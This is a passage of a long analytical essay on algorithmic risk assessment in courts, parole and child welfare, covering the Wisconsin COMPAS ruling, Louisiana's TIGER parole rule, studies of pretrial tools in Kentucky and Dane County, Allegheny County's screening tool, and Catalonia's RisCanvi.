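The court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may consider it when identifying low-risk people to keep out of prison, assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and setting the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether community supervision would be safe. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

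Every presentence report with a COMPAS score now has to list these limits, along with five cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the items and calculates the scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify a high-risk group but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk.
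- The software compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected this list to change. If someone did test COMPAS in Wisconsin, for example, reports should drop that caution or explain the results.

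The word "determinative" is harder to define. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether a man can live safely in the community, but the score must not determine whether he goes to prison. These questions are nearly the same, because a judge who finds that he cannot live safely in the community has usually decided to imprison him. The court did not say how much weight is too much. It accepted the use of the score in Loomis's case because other facts supported the sentence and the judge said that he would have imposed it anyway. On that reading, a score is determinative if the sentence would have been different without it.

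Chief Justice Roggensack saw a related difficulty and wrote separately to clarify that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. She thought the majority had used the two words interchangeably. Her distinction is easy to apply when a judge mentions a score only in passing, which is how she read Loomis's hearing. It is harder to apply when a judge is torn between probation and a short prison term, and a high score leads her to choose prison. The judge has considered the score as one factor among several, but it has also changed the outcome. She has broken the rule if "determinative" means that the score made the difference, but not if it means that the score was her only real reason. Green's complaint about circular reasoning applies here too.

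### Whether the warnings help a judge to find an error

All five cautions are about COMPAS in general and are the same in every report. A judge who learns that some studies found too many high ratings among minority defendants still can't tell whether the rating in front of her is too high, or by how much. She can only give every COMPAS score less weight, whether it is right or wrong. If Martin's report had included such a list, the judge might have trusted his "high risk" rating less, but she would have been just as doubtful about a "high risk" rating based on five true answers. The cautions therefore support informing oversight, because they help a judge discount a score but give her no means of validating one.

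The list of 21 answers is much more useful for that purpose. A judge can check "12 arrests" against the criminal record in the same file. But the court did not tell judges to do so. It mentioned the list to show that Loomis had had his chance to verify the answers, which leaves the checking to the defendant. He knows his own history best, but as Rodríguez discovered, knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't get it changed. The court's reasoning also applies only to answers that the defendant can see. The list in Loomis's report covered his past record, while Northpointe's guide also mentions some use of information about criminal associates and drug use.

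Justice Abrahamson would have gone further and required judges to explain on the record how relevant the tool was to the case and what its strengths and weaknesses were. An appeal court could then see whether the judge had understood it. This requirement could still miss a false entry, because a judge can explain COMPAS well without opening the criminal file. Abrahamson also described how little her own court had understood. The justices repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers, and over her dissent they had refused to let Northpointe file a brief on the subject. A trial judge with a page of cautions is unlikely to understand the tool any better.

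Critics of the ruling object that the court relied on the judge's discretion to make up for doubts about the tool. They think someone should establish that a score uses the right facts in the right way before any court uses it. A judge cannot correct a flawed tool case by case, because she does not know which scores are wrong. Wisconsin had not tested COMPAS on its own population before judges there began to use it, and the court responded by requiring reports to include this fact.

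Decent arguments support the court's position. In an earlier case, the court had warned against conclusions about human nature that merely seem right at the moment, and without scores judges would have less evidence to check such conclusions against. A ban on scores would also deprive low-risk defendants of evidence that could keep them out of prison. A sentence has to serve purposes that COMPAS was not built to address, such as deterrence and retribution, so someone has to weigh the risk against everything else. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

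These are good reasons to leave the sentence to a judge, but much weaker reasons to expect the judge to notice a bad score. The main evidence that the score had done no harm was a statement by a judge defending his own sentence, and people are bad at telling how a number they have already read affected them. Measuring this effect requires comparing decisions made with and without scores.

### TIGER becomes a condition of parole

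Louisiana's score is called Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry, or TIGER. ProPublica, which investigated it with Verite News in 2025, traced it to a 2014 federal initiative to reduce prison populations. The state's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, said prisons were supposed to flood the people at highest risk with counselling, therapy and job training so that fewer of them came back.

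The parole board began using TIGER scores in 2018 as one consideration among several. A good score could help a prisoner's case for parole. Louisiana State University reports that Theortric Givens left Angola prison after 44 years partly because TIGER rated him low-risk.

Most of TIGER's data come from a prisoner's past, including his crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and any earlier revocation of parole. The tool has no item for what he has done in prison to rehabilitate himself. Megan Stevenson, an economist and criminal-justice professor, told ProPublica that some of these items disadvantage particular groups. People from poor areas have had fewer chances to work. Black people use illegal drugs at about the same rate as white people, but police and courts arrest and convict them more often.

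The Louisiana Legislature's *2017 Louisiana Laws* (2017) already made a low-risk rating a condition of one route to parole. Under the general voting rules, a prisoner who had a low-risk rating and met several other conditions needed only two votes from a panel of three, while others needed all three. Since the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) took effect in August 2024, the board can grant parole only if the prisoner is rated low-risk and the panel is unanimous.

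| TIGER category | Votes needed before August 2024 (panel of three) | Votes needed since August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low, with the other conditions met | Two | Three |
| Moderate or high | Three | No vote can grant parole |

The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024) lists the other conditions. A prisoner must have gone 36 months without a major disciplinary offence, taken 100 hours of pre-release classes if his prison offers them, finished any drug treatment he needs and completed a course such as literacy or job training. He can work towards all of these, but he cannot change his age at first arrest.

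The rule mainly affects people who were already in prison. The House Legislative Services' *Digest* (2024) describes a companion bill to end parole, with some exceptions, for offences committed from August 2024 onwards, and the legislature abolished parole for nearly everyone convicted of offences from then on. Even Parole Project, a group that helps people leaving prison, misjudged what the package would do. Its *Our Perspective on Louisiana's 2024 Crime Special Session* (2024) assured readers that those already eligible for parole would stay eligible, but by mid-December the parole board had cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' risk scores.

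### Calvin Alexander and Alonzo Allen

One of the cancelled hearings was Calvin Alexander's. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. His daughter had prepared a room for him. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk.

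Earlier parole violations significantly affect the score, and Alexander had one. While on parole for a 1994 drug conviction, he had drunk alcohol and stayed out after curfew. He admitted this to ProPublica in answers he dictated to a fellow prisoner because he cannot read or write. Officials had told him that nothing he did could change his score.

Alonzo Allen had the same TIGER rating and a similar criminal history, but his hearing took place in 2021. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun, and the authorities had revoked his parole twice. At the hearing, the prison warden praised his work on his addictions and said he had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member, Alvin Roche', asked whether the instrument might be wrong and whether Allen thought he could prove it. Allen said he did. The board voted unanimously to parole him,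 as his moderate rating apparently required. Nearly four years later he was sober, working full time as a truck driver and complying with his parole.

Unlike Alexander, Allen could present evidence to people who were free to act on it. Allen's success does not prove that his rating was wrong, since many people rated moderate risk never reoffend. The board might also have refused Alexander parole without the new law, since some members already refused it to anyone above low risk.

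### What the parole board can still decide

The board still interviews prisoners whom TIGER rates low-risk and can refuse them parole, but it can no longer release anyone with a bad score. In July 2025, Tyrone Charles, who had spent three decades in prison for armed robbery, told a three-member panel what he had learned there. He was denied parole because one member voted no.

Seven criminal-justice experts told ProPublica that no state besides Louisiana uses risk scores to automatically exclude large parts of its prison population from parole. European law restricts decisions that rest on a computed score alone. Several former parole board members did not object to TIGER as one factor among many. But Keith Jones, who served from 2018 to 2020, asked why Louisiana still had a parole board if a score could take away its authority.

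The bill's author, State Senator Patrick McMath, defended it on grounds of efficiency, saying that hopeless applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved early release. Efficiency is a reasonable aim for a board with too many cases, but the board's own reports show that it was already hearing 40 per cent fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016.

Parole has since become rare. In a follow-up, ProPublica counted 858 prisoners paroled in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024, and 185 in the two years after. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. If the board had kept granting parole at its old rate, those 714 hearings would have freed about 343 people. So roughly three quarters of the decline comes from the drop in hearings, and the rest from a stricter board, most of whose members Landry had appointed. The risk score explains only some of the drop in hearings.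 The law also requires a longer clean record, and the board's executive director, Francis Abbott, notes that a 2017 reform had already led to the release of many people with simpler cases.

Several legal scholars doubt that the rule is constitutional. The US Constitution forbids laws that retroactively make a sentence harsher, and Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence. In her view, the state took that chance away from prisoners like Alexander and left them no way to earn it back.

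The legislature has since amended its parole law but kept the low-risk condition. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 208* (2025) extended the requirement of a 36-month clean record to more groups, including many people serving life sentences. It also created a separate parole route for some foreign prisoners whom the federal government wants to deport. The governor and the local district attorney must both approve a hearing under that route, and the listed conditions do not include a low risk score.

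### Data entry and the cut-off

Suppose a clerk enters a parole revocation that belongs to another man with the same name, and the error raises a prisoner's TIGER score from low to moderate. In 2021 the board could still hear prisoners with moderate scores, so he could have told it about the error, and it could have released him without waiting for anyone to correct the score. Now he has to get the entry changed before the board can hear him. The prison official who copies out his record, perhaps without knowing it, has more influence over his release than any board member.

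The developers' own tests will not find an error such as a clerk confusing two prisoners. LSU describes checking newer versions of its algorithms by ten-fold cross-validation, in which researchers split their data into ten parts, fit the formula to nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. This shows whether the formula stays stable across many people.

Better data entry would not have helped Alexander, however, because he admits that he broke the terms of his parole and the entry was accurate. Two decisions kept him from a hearing: how much weight to give old violations, and where to set the cut-off between "low" and "moderate" risk. Senate Bill No. 5 requires a low-risk rating from a validated instrument that the secretary of the corrections department has approved, but it leaves the items, their weights and the cut-off to the people who design and approve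 that instrument.

A cut-off that suits a treatment programme may be far too low for a parole rule. Let p be the chance that a person reoffends, M the harm of wrongly treating him as low-risk and F the harm of wrongly treating him as a higher risk. Placing him in the higher category does less expected harm when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

If the higher category only brings extra counselling, F is small. With invented values of 1 for F and 9 for M, the cut-off should be a 10 per cent chance of reoffending. If the higher category means years more in prison, F is much larger. Someone who considers that harm as grave as a missed reoffender would set F at 9 too, which would move the cut-off to 50 per cent. People will disagree about these values. Under the old rules a board member could apply her own to each prisoner, but under the new rules whoever sets the cut-off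 chooses them for everybody.

About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, have a moderate or high risk rating, although not all of them would otherwise be eligible for parole. If the department moved the cut-off so that one in ten of them became low-risk, 1,300 more people would meet the risk requirement for parole without a vote in the legislature or any change in their behavior.

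## When people overrule a score: pretrial judges and child-welfare screeners

Louisiana's parole board can no longer release a prisoner whose score is too high. Officials elsewhere can usually overrule a score. Researchers have studied how they use that discretion at bail hearings in Kentucky and in Dane County, Wisconsin, and at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In all three places, the score came with a default recommendation, so researchers could see when an official departed from it.

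### Kentucky's recommendation against money bail

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides within minutes the terms on which the defendant can leave jail. Judges often set money bail, a sum the defendant must post before release. Before 2011, they could already see whether the defendant's computed risk of missing court or being rearrested before trial was low, moderate or high, but the state did not advise them on how to use that rating.

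A new policy in June 2011 required judges to consider the risk level. The state also recommended that they set no money bail for defendants rated low or moderate, so a judge who set it anyway was overriding the default. The state made no such recommendation for defendants rated high.

Megan Stevenson, the economist who later criticised TIGER's items, wrote the first detailed study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. She pointed out that there was virtually no evidence on how risk tools affected imprisonment, crime or racial disparities once judges had them. The Intercept (2020) reported her finding that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, and by more among those rated low or moderate. By the beginning of 2016, over half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson said judges were "going back to their prior ways".

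Her study measured the effect of the whole 2011 package. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used data from 2011 to 2013 to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. She first used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in decisions about low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants. This cancels out anything that affected all defendants equally in June 2011. Lenient decisions, meaning those without money bail, became about 50 per cent more common in the low and moderate groups.

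She then looked only at defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high. People just above and just below it are almost equally risky, but only those below get the lenient recommendation. The label "high" might discourage a judge from leniency even without a recommendation, so she subtracted the gap that already existed at this cut-off before the reform. The remaining increase was around 40 per cent.

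Some of that could still come from the new duty to consider the risk level, if judges had ignored it before. To test this, Albright examined the cut-off between low and moderate, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. She compared the jump in decisions there before and after the reform, and estimated that judges had already been using the labels in about 80 per cent of cases. She attributes the remaining increase of 30 to 40 per cent near the moderate-high cut-off to the recommendation alone. She also checked people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points, even though a judge could learn almost nothing new from their label.

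Albright argues that a judge who releases someone on her own initiative takes all the blame if that person commits a crime, but if the state recommended the release, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. Green feared that oversight would shift blame from bad tools to the staff who use them, but in Albright's account judges can also shift blame to the designers. Her results fit this explanation better than the theory that judges simply learned something about risk, though the results don't show what any judge was thinking.

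Recommendations also make data-entry errors more harmful. Suppose a duplicated conviction moves a Kentucky defendant from moderate to high risk, as one moved Martin from medium to high. The judge sees a more alarming label, and the defendant also loses a recommendation that makes lenient decisions considerably more common for people near the cut-off.

Judges correct some wrong recommendations, but not reliably. Some evidence comes from sentencing guidelines, an older way of steering judges, because people make mistakes when calculating the recommended sentences. Albright cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who found that errors in either direction affected sentences. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes research from Maryland in which judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations but were more likely to go along with mistakenly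 low ones for violent offences.

### Who benefits when judges override

According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, a 2019 working paper by Albright found that the gap in jail rates between Black and white defendants in Kentucky grew after the reform, for two reasons. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

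The difference between counties can widen the racial gap even if every judge treats everyone in her courtroom alike. If the counties that adopt a lenient policy are mostly white, white defendants get most of the benefit. Training judges to be impartial would not fix that, but getting more counties to follow the policy might. The difference in overrides is more troubling because those defendants had the same risk rating. It could reflect prejudice or something in the cases that the score left out, and the override rate alone cannot show which.

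Stevenson and Doleac (2018) studied Kentucky and Virginia and concluded that the effects of risk tools depend crucially on how judges use them. Racial differences that arise from overrides appear only in the decisions, so a developer cannot find them by testing the formula before anyone uses it.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

Kentucky changed its rules for all judges at once, so Stevenson and Albright had to estimate what would have happened without the reform. In Dane County, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab and the county ran a randomized trial of the PSA, the nine-item pretrial score. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, they randomly assigned half of the first hearings to include the score. The judge (officially a court commissioner) and the lawyers on both sides received it only at those hearings.

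The judge chose between a signature bond, under which the defendant pays nothing, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before leaving jail. A formula combined the PSA's three scores with local policy to recommend one or the other, and the judge was free to disagree. Some defendants given cash bail paid it and left jail, while some with signature bonds stayed because another authority, such as immigration, had asked the jail to hold them.

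Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues published the latest analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, in September 2025. It covers 1,891 first arrests, around 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and they present the results as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final findings. A 2024 preprint of the paper gives the number of cases in which the judge and the PSA agreed. The PSA produced a recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge never saw it.

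| PSA recommendation and judge's decision | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| PSA signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| **Share of disagreement** | **30.1%** | **24.5%** |

Judges who saw the PSA's recommendation went against it in about a quarter of cases, while judges who had not seen it reached a different result from the recommendation in 30 per cent. Seeing the PSA therefore lowered the rate of disagreement by only 5.6 percentage points, and most of the overrides were probably decisions that the judges would have made anyway. Judges set cash bail in about 25 per cent of cases with or without the PSA. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have set it in about 36 per cent.

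### Whether the judges' decisions were correct

Ben-Michael and colleagues judge whether a decision was correct by what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Cash bail is a false positive if the defendant would not have committed a new offence, and a signature bond is a false negative if he does commit one. Nobody can observe how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so nobody can count the false positives. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

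Randomisation makes it possible to compare the two halves of the trial anyway. Let N be the share of defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Chance decided which hearings had the PSA, so N should be about the same in both halves. Each of these defendants gets either a signature bond, which is a correct release (C), or cash bail, which is a false positive (F):

C + F = N, both with and without the PSA

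F with PSA − F without PSA = C without PSA − C with PSA

Court records show the number of correct releases. If judges with the PSA made two fewer correct releases per hundred defendants, they must have made two more false positives. This assumes the PSA affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. Defence lawyers also received the PSA and could have told their clients about it, but that would matter only if it changed the clients' behaviour.

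The PSA did not make the judges' decisions significantly more accurate. For new offences, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in false positives, false negatives or the overall error rate, either for all defendants or for white, non-white, male or female defendants separately. They report the same in the preprint for missed court dates and violent offences. They also found that judges who saw the PSA did not become significantly better at choosing which of its recommendations to override.

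No decisions in the trial were made by the PSA alone, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results it could have produced, given the data. The PSA alone would clearly have produced more false positives than the judges did, while the difference in false negatives was mostly too small to be significant. The judges' decisions are preferable if an unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new offence. Below that ratio the data do not show which is better, and they do not show the PSA to be better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a large language model, and its decisions were also harsher than the judges'.

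This comparison partly reflects where Dane County put its cut-offs. A formula that recommends cash bail for 36 per cent of defendants will produce more false positives than judges who set it for 25 per cent, unless the formula is much better at picking out the right people. The county could have made its table more lenient without changing the scores.

The trial's final report suggests that the scores were weak as well. In a summary in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report that seeing the PSA moved judges modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new offences, 45 per cent got signature bonds when the judge saw the PSA and 58 per cent when the judge did not. Most of that difference came from judges setting bail of $500 or less instead. The rate of new offences did not change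 significantly (28 per cent of cases in the PSA group and 27 per cent in the other), nor did missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA did not separate risky defendants from others well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail itself may have little effect, since they estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision.

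If that estimate is right, it is generous to call many cash bail decisions "correct". Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would have reoffended on a signature bond, even if they would also have reoffended on cash bail. They acknowledge that their method considers only behaviour on a signature bond, and say that accounting for behaviour under both conditions would require stronger assumptions.

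Dane County acted before these results were available. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, when the two-year follow-up had barely begun. Ben-Michael and colleagues later calculated that the county should show it only in extreme cases, where the scores for missing court and new offences are fairly high and the PSA also flags a risk of violence. Even that rule would prevent only about one wrong decision in a hundred.

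### A fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool

The Dane County trial compares scores with defendants' later behaviour and does not test what officials do when the data behind a score are wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County made it possible to study how officials respond to such errors.

Workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records on everyone involved in a call. It estimates how likely each child is to be placed outside the home, and how likely someone is to call about the child again. Each estimate becomes a number from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest number for any child on the call. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the case is labelled a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's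 approval to decide against an investigation.

The county later found that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs. When the software looked up certain records during a call, it wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could look like one with little or none. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off.

De-Arteaga and colleagues recovered the correct scores by recalculating the inputs from the county's records and rerunning the model. For each call, they could then compare the score the worker saw with the correct one. The recovered scores are imperfect because some facts had changed in the meantime, such as which adult the county regarded as the perpetrator. They excluded calls without a score, calls the county was legally required to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 calls.

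The workers did pay attention to the tool. They chose to investigate about 45 per cent of cases both before and after it arrived, probably because the county investigates as many as it has the capacity for, but they chose different cases. Among cases whose correct score made investigation mandatory, the share they chose to investigate rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Workers also overruled the tool often, and more often when it was wrong. They did not investigate 34 per cent of all cases that carried the mandatory label and 43 per cent of those that should not have carried it, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

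Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. Cases that should have been mandatory had about the same chance of being investigated whatever score the worker saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

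So far, "wrong" has meant that the displayed score differed from the one the tool should have produced, but even the correct score could be a poor measure of a family's risk. The investigations provide a separate check. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county went on to provide services in over half of those with scores that were too low, but in only 15 per cent of the others. The social workers who visited the families apparently agreed that the underscored cases were more serious, though their findings cover only the cases that someone chose to investigate.

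The workers were much worse at protecting families from scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, they investigated cases with inflated scores about as often as cases with correct ones. Families wrongly given the mandatory label were still investigated more than half the time.

### What the hotline workers could see

The hotline workers had heard the call and could open the public records from which the tool drew its data. Those records were still correct, because the fault affected only the tool's copy of a family's history. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether later hires, who had never worked without a score, would have done as well.

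Unlike a PSA report, the Allegheny tool did not show its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing them might have helped workers discover the fault, because someone who knew a family's history would have noticed the zeros. But workers might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

A worker could make the right decision without realising that the score was wrong. If she had read about a child's earlier removal from home, she would probably order an investigation whether the screen showed 6 or 18. This is informing oversight at its best, but the score stayed wrong, as it did in Martin's case. The next family with the same missing records got a wrong score too, and depended on the next worker to read the file. Dutch probation staff and courts also failed to detect a fault in a risk score.

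Overrides widened racial disparities in Kentucky but not in Allegheny. After the tool arrived in Allegheny, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among cases where investigation should have been mandatory, the rate did not vary with neighbourhood poverty.

### Experiments with lay people

The Allegheny findings surprised researchers partly because earlier experiments had suggested the opposite. In 2019 Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen published pretrial experiments in which lay people predicted how defendants would behave, some with the help of a risk score. The score made their predictions more accurate, but they still did worse than the score alone, and they used it in ways that increased racial disparities. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the same pattern in research from that period.

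In the Dane County analysis, by contrast, real judges made fewer unnecessary bail decisions than the PSA would have made alone. However, participants in an experiment work from a short written description, whereas a judge hears the lawyers and sees the defendant. The studies also measured different things. Green and Chen compared predictions, while Ben-Michael and colleagues compared bail decisions, which also depend on the county's cut-offs. A score could therefore predict better than lay people and still come with a recommendation worse than a judge's decision.

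Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the research on risk scores and considers separately how well a tool predicts, how its predictions compare with people's, and how its advice changes what judges do. He finds that tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that researchers still know little about how judges' responses to advice vary.

Practice may explain part of the difference between lay people and professionals. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) responds to a review of many experiments in which people working with an AI did not, on average, beat the better of the two working alone. It stresses that people need to learn the correct answer after each case to judge their own accuracy and the AI's. A judge may hear that someone she released was rearrested, but she never learns which of the people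 she kept in jail would have caused no trouble. Years of experience could therefore make her more cautious without making her more accurate.

### Himmelreich's case for deferring to the machine

In the talk abstract *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people overrule advice at the wrong moments. They mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they rely on their own judgement when the advice would help them most. He concludes that decision-makers who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to following the AI, and he thinks others may impose the commitment on those who refuse. Louisiana's legislature imposed a similar commitment on its parole board, but only for prisoners with bad scores.

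The Allegheny workers seem to be a counterexample, because they overruled the tool more often when it was wrong. If they had been bound to the displayed score, they would have ignored some of the children at greatest risk. But they could see facts the tool had lost, an advantage that Himmelreich's argument does not consider. They only needed to know that a family's history was not blank, not to predict the future better than the tool.

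Himmelreich's argument applies better when the inputs are right, the prediction is sound, and an official thinks she knows better. The Allegheny study provides little evidence about such cases. Workers also overruled many mandatory labels that were correct, but De-Arteaga and colleagues did not determine whether those children would have benefited from an investigation. Some of these overrides may have been the mistakes Himmelreich describes, while others may have had good reasons outside the score, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

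Himmelreich's remedy fares badly in a more direct test from Dane County. Judges there would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail if they had always followed the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for cases in which a judge should simply follow the PSA and found only the rare ones with many risk factors, where the gain was tiny. Himmelreich claims only that humans should be out of the loop in some situations, so he could fairly reply that the PSA was not good enough to defer to. But a court would need a study like this one to know whether its own tool was good enough.

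Deference also makes checkpoints before the score more important because, as under Louisiana's parole rule, nobody can make up for a wrong input later. Before adopting Himmelreich's proposal, an agency would need a reliable way to find wrong inputs.

### Reading an override rate

Agencies often report how frequently their staff override a score, because overrides are easy to count. But excellent and terrible oversight can produce the same override rate. For example, two offices might each receive 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 20 are wrong.

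| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden (of 20) | 16 | 4 |
| Right recommendations overridden (of 80) | 4 | 16 |
| **Override rate** | **20%** | **20%** |
| Wrong decisions without any overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions after overrides | 8 | 32 |

Both offices override one recommendation in five. Office A corrects most of the tool's errors, while Office B would make fewer errors if it always followed the tool.

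More generally, let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of wrong ones that staff override, and f the share of right ones that they override. Then

override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

and overrides reduce the number of wrong decisions only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f.

The second condition is hard to meet when a tool is usually right. Suppose 10 per cent of its recommendations are wrong, and a careful official overrides 60 per cent of those but only 10 per cent of the right ones. In every hundred cases she corrects six errors and creates nine, so she makes the results worse even though she is far better at spotting wrong recommendations than someone guessing.

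A low override rate is just as ambiguous, since it may mean that the tool is good, that staff have stopped checking, or that an override takes too much paperwork. The same is true of the override rates that Spanish authorities report for their prison and police tools. A rising rate, as in Kentucky, may mean that judges have returned to old habits or that they have learned where the score fails.

To tell these apart, an agency has to decide what it means by a wrong recommendation. If it means one based on false data, it can recalculate a sample of scores from the original records and check whether staff departed more often from the faulty ones, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did. If it means a prediction that did not come true, it needs a comparison like Dane County's, because the outcomes of the people it released cannot show how those it did not release would have behaved. An official may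 also think a score is accurate but give more weight to something else, such as a defendant's sick child. Only her written reasons can show whether she overrode the score for that reason or because she thought it was wrong.

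## RisCanvi and VioGén: officials who enter the answers and confirm the result

In two Spanish systems, the officials who enter the answers, or their close colleagues, also review the resulting risk level. In Dane County, by contrast, judges did not fill in the PSA, and in Allegheny County software collected the records behind each score. In Catalan prisons, staff answer the items in RisCanvi, and they or their colleagues then confirm or change the risk level it computes. In most of Spain, a police officer who hears a woman's account of violence by her partner enters the answers into VioGén and decides whether to raise the level it displays.

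### RisCanvi's short and full versions

Catalonia introduced RisCanvi ("risk change") in 2009. It rates five risks: that a prisoner will harm himself, be violent in prison, break the terms of his sentence (for instance on leave), reoffend after release, or reoffend violently. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, an article from a non-profit that investigates automated systems, reports that psychologists, criminologists, social workers and educators interview each prisoner every six months and enter the answers into the software. About 750 people work with it.

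The short version of RisCanvi, called the screening, has ten items and rates each risk high or low. Staff move on to the full version, which has 43 items and adds a medium level, if any risk is rated high or they think it necessary. People convicted of violent crimes go straight to the full version because their screenings always led to it.

Staff answer the items with yes, maybe or no. Some answers come from the prisoner's file, while others, such as whether he has shown a limited response to psychological treatment, depend on an official's opinion. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), a study by legal scholars and statisticians in Valencia, questions several of the more intimate items. The assessment can include a prisoner's sex life and his relatives' criminal records, which he cannot control.

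Many prisoners have no current rating for officials to confirm. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025) reports that in December 2024 about 68 per cent of Catalonia's 8,488 prisoners had a full assessment and 13 per cent a screening. The study it covers found that 79 per cent of the prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. The justice department said this was because some had only just arrived or were awaiting trial, and others had not had the full assessment.

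### How the software computes a level

*Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit that Dribia Data Research carried out for the Catalan government, describes the screening for violence in prison. Only five facts count towards the risk level in that screening. Prisoner A, an invented example, is serving a sentence, has a history of violence and lacks money.

| Fact | Points if true | Prisoner A |
|---|---|---|
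| Already sentenced, not awaiting trial | −3 | −3 |
| History of violence | 3 | 3 |
| Behaviour problems in prison | 3 | 0 |
| Drug or alcohol problems | 3 | 0 |
| Lack of money | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **2 (low)** |

The cut-off for "high" in this example is 5 points. Prisoner A would reach it if an official also answered yes to drug or alcohol problems. A man with the same history who was still awaiting trial would also reach it, because he would not get the three-point deduction.

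Staff are more likely to catch a screening error that makes a risk look high than one that makes every risk look low. After a high result, they go on to the full version and may discover the mistake there. When every risk looks low, they usually stop, and nobody looks again for six months.

RisCanvi computes three of its five levels by adding points like this, using weights that experts chose in 2010. For general reoffending and for breaking a sentence, it uses logistic regression, a formula whose weights come from the records of past prisoners. If s is the sum of a prisoner's weights, the formula converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

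p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The software then rescales the result and applies the cut-offs. The department has not updated these weights or cut-offs since 2017.

The auditors also read the program and found that it did not quite match its description: for the screening on breaking a sentence, the documentation gave a cut-off of 3.20, but the software used 0.97. The code was undocumented, so any question about it had to go to one consultant at an outside supplier. A psychologist confirming a level could hardly have noticed the discrepancy, because she can compare the level with the prisoner she interviewed but not with the formula.

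### Who confirms the level, and how often it changes

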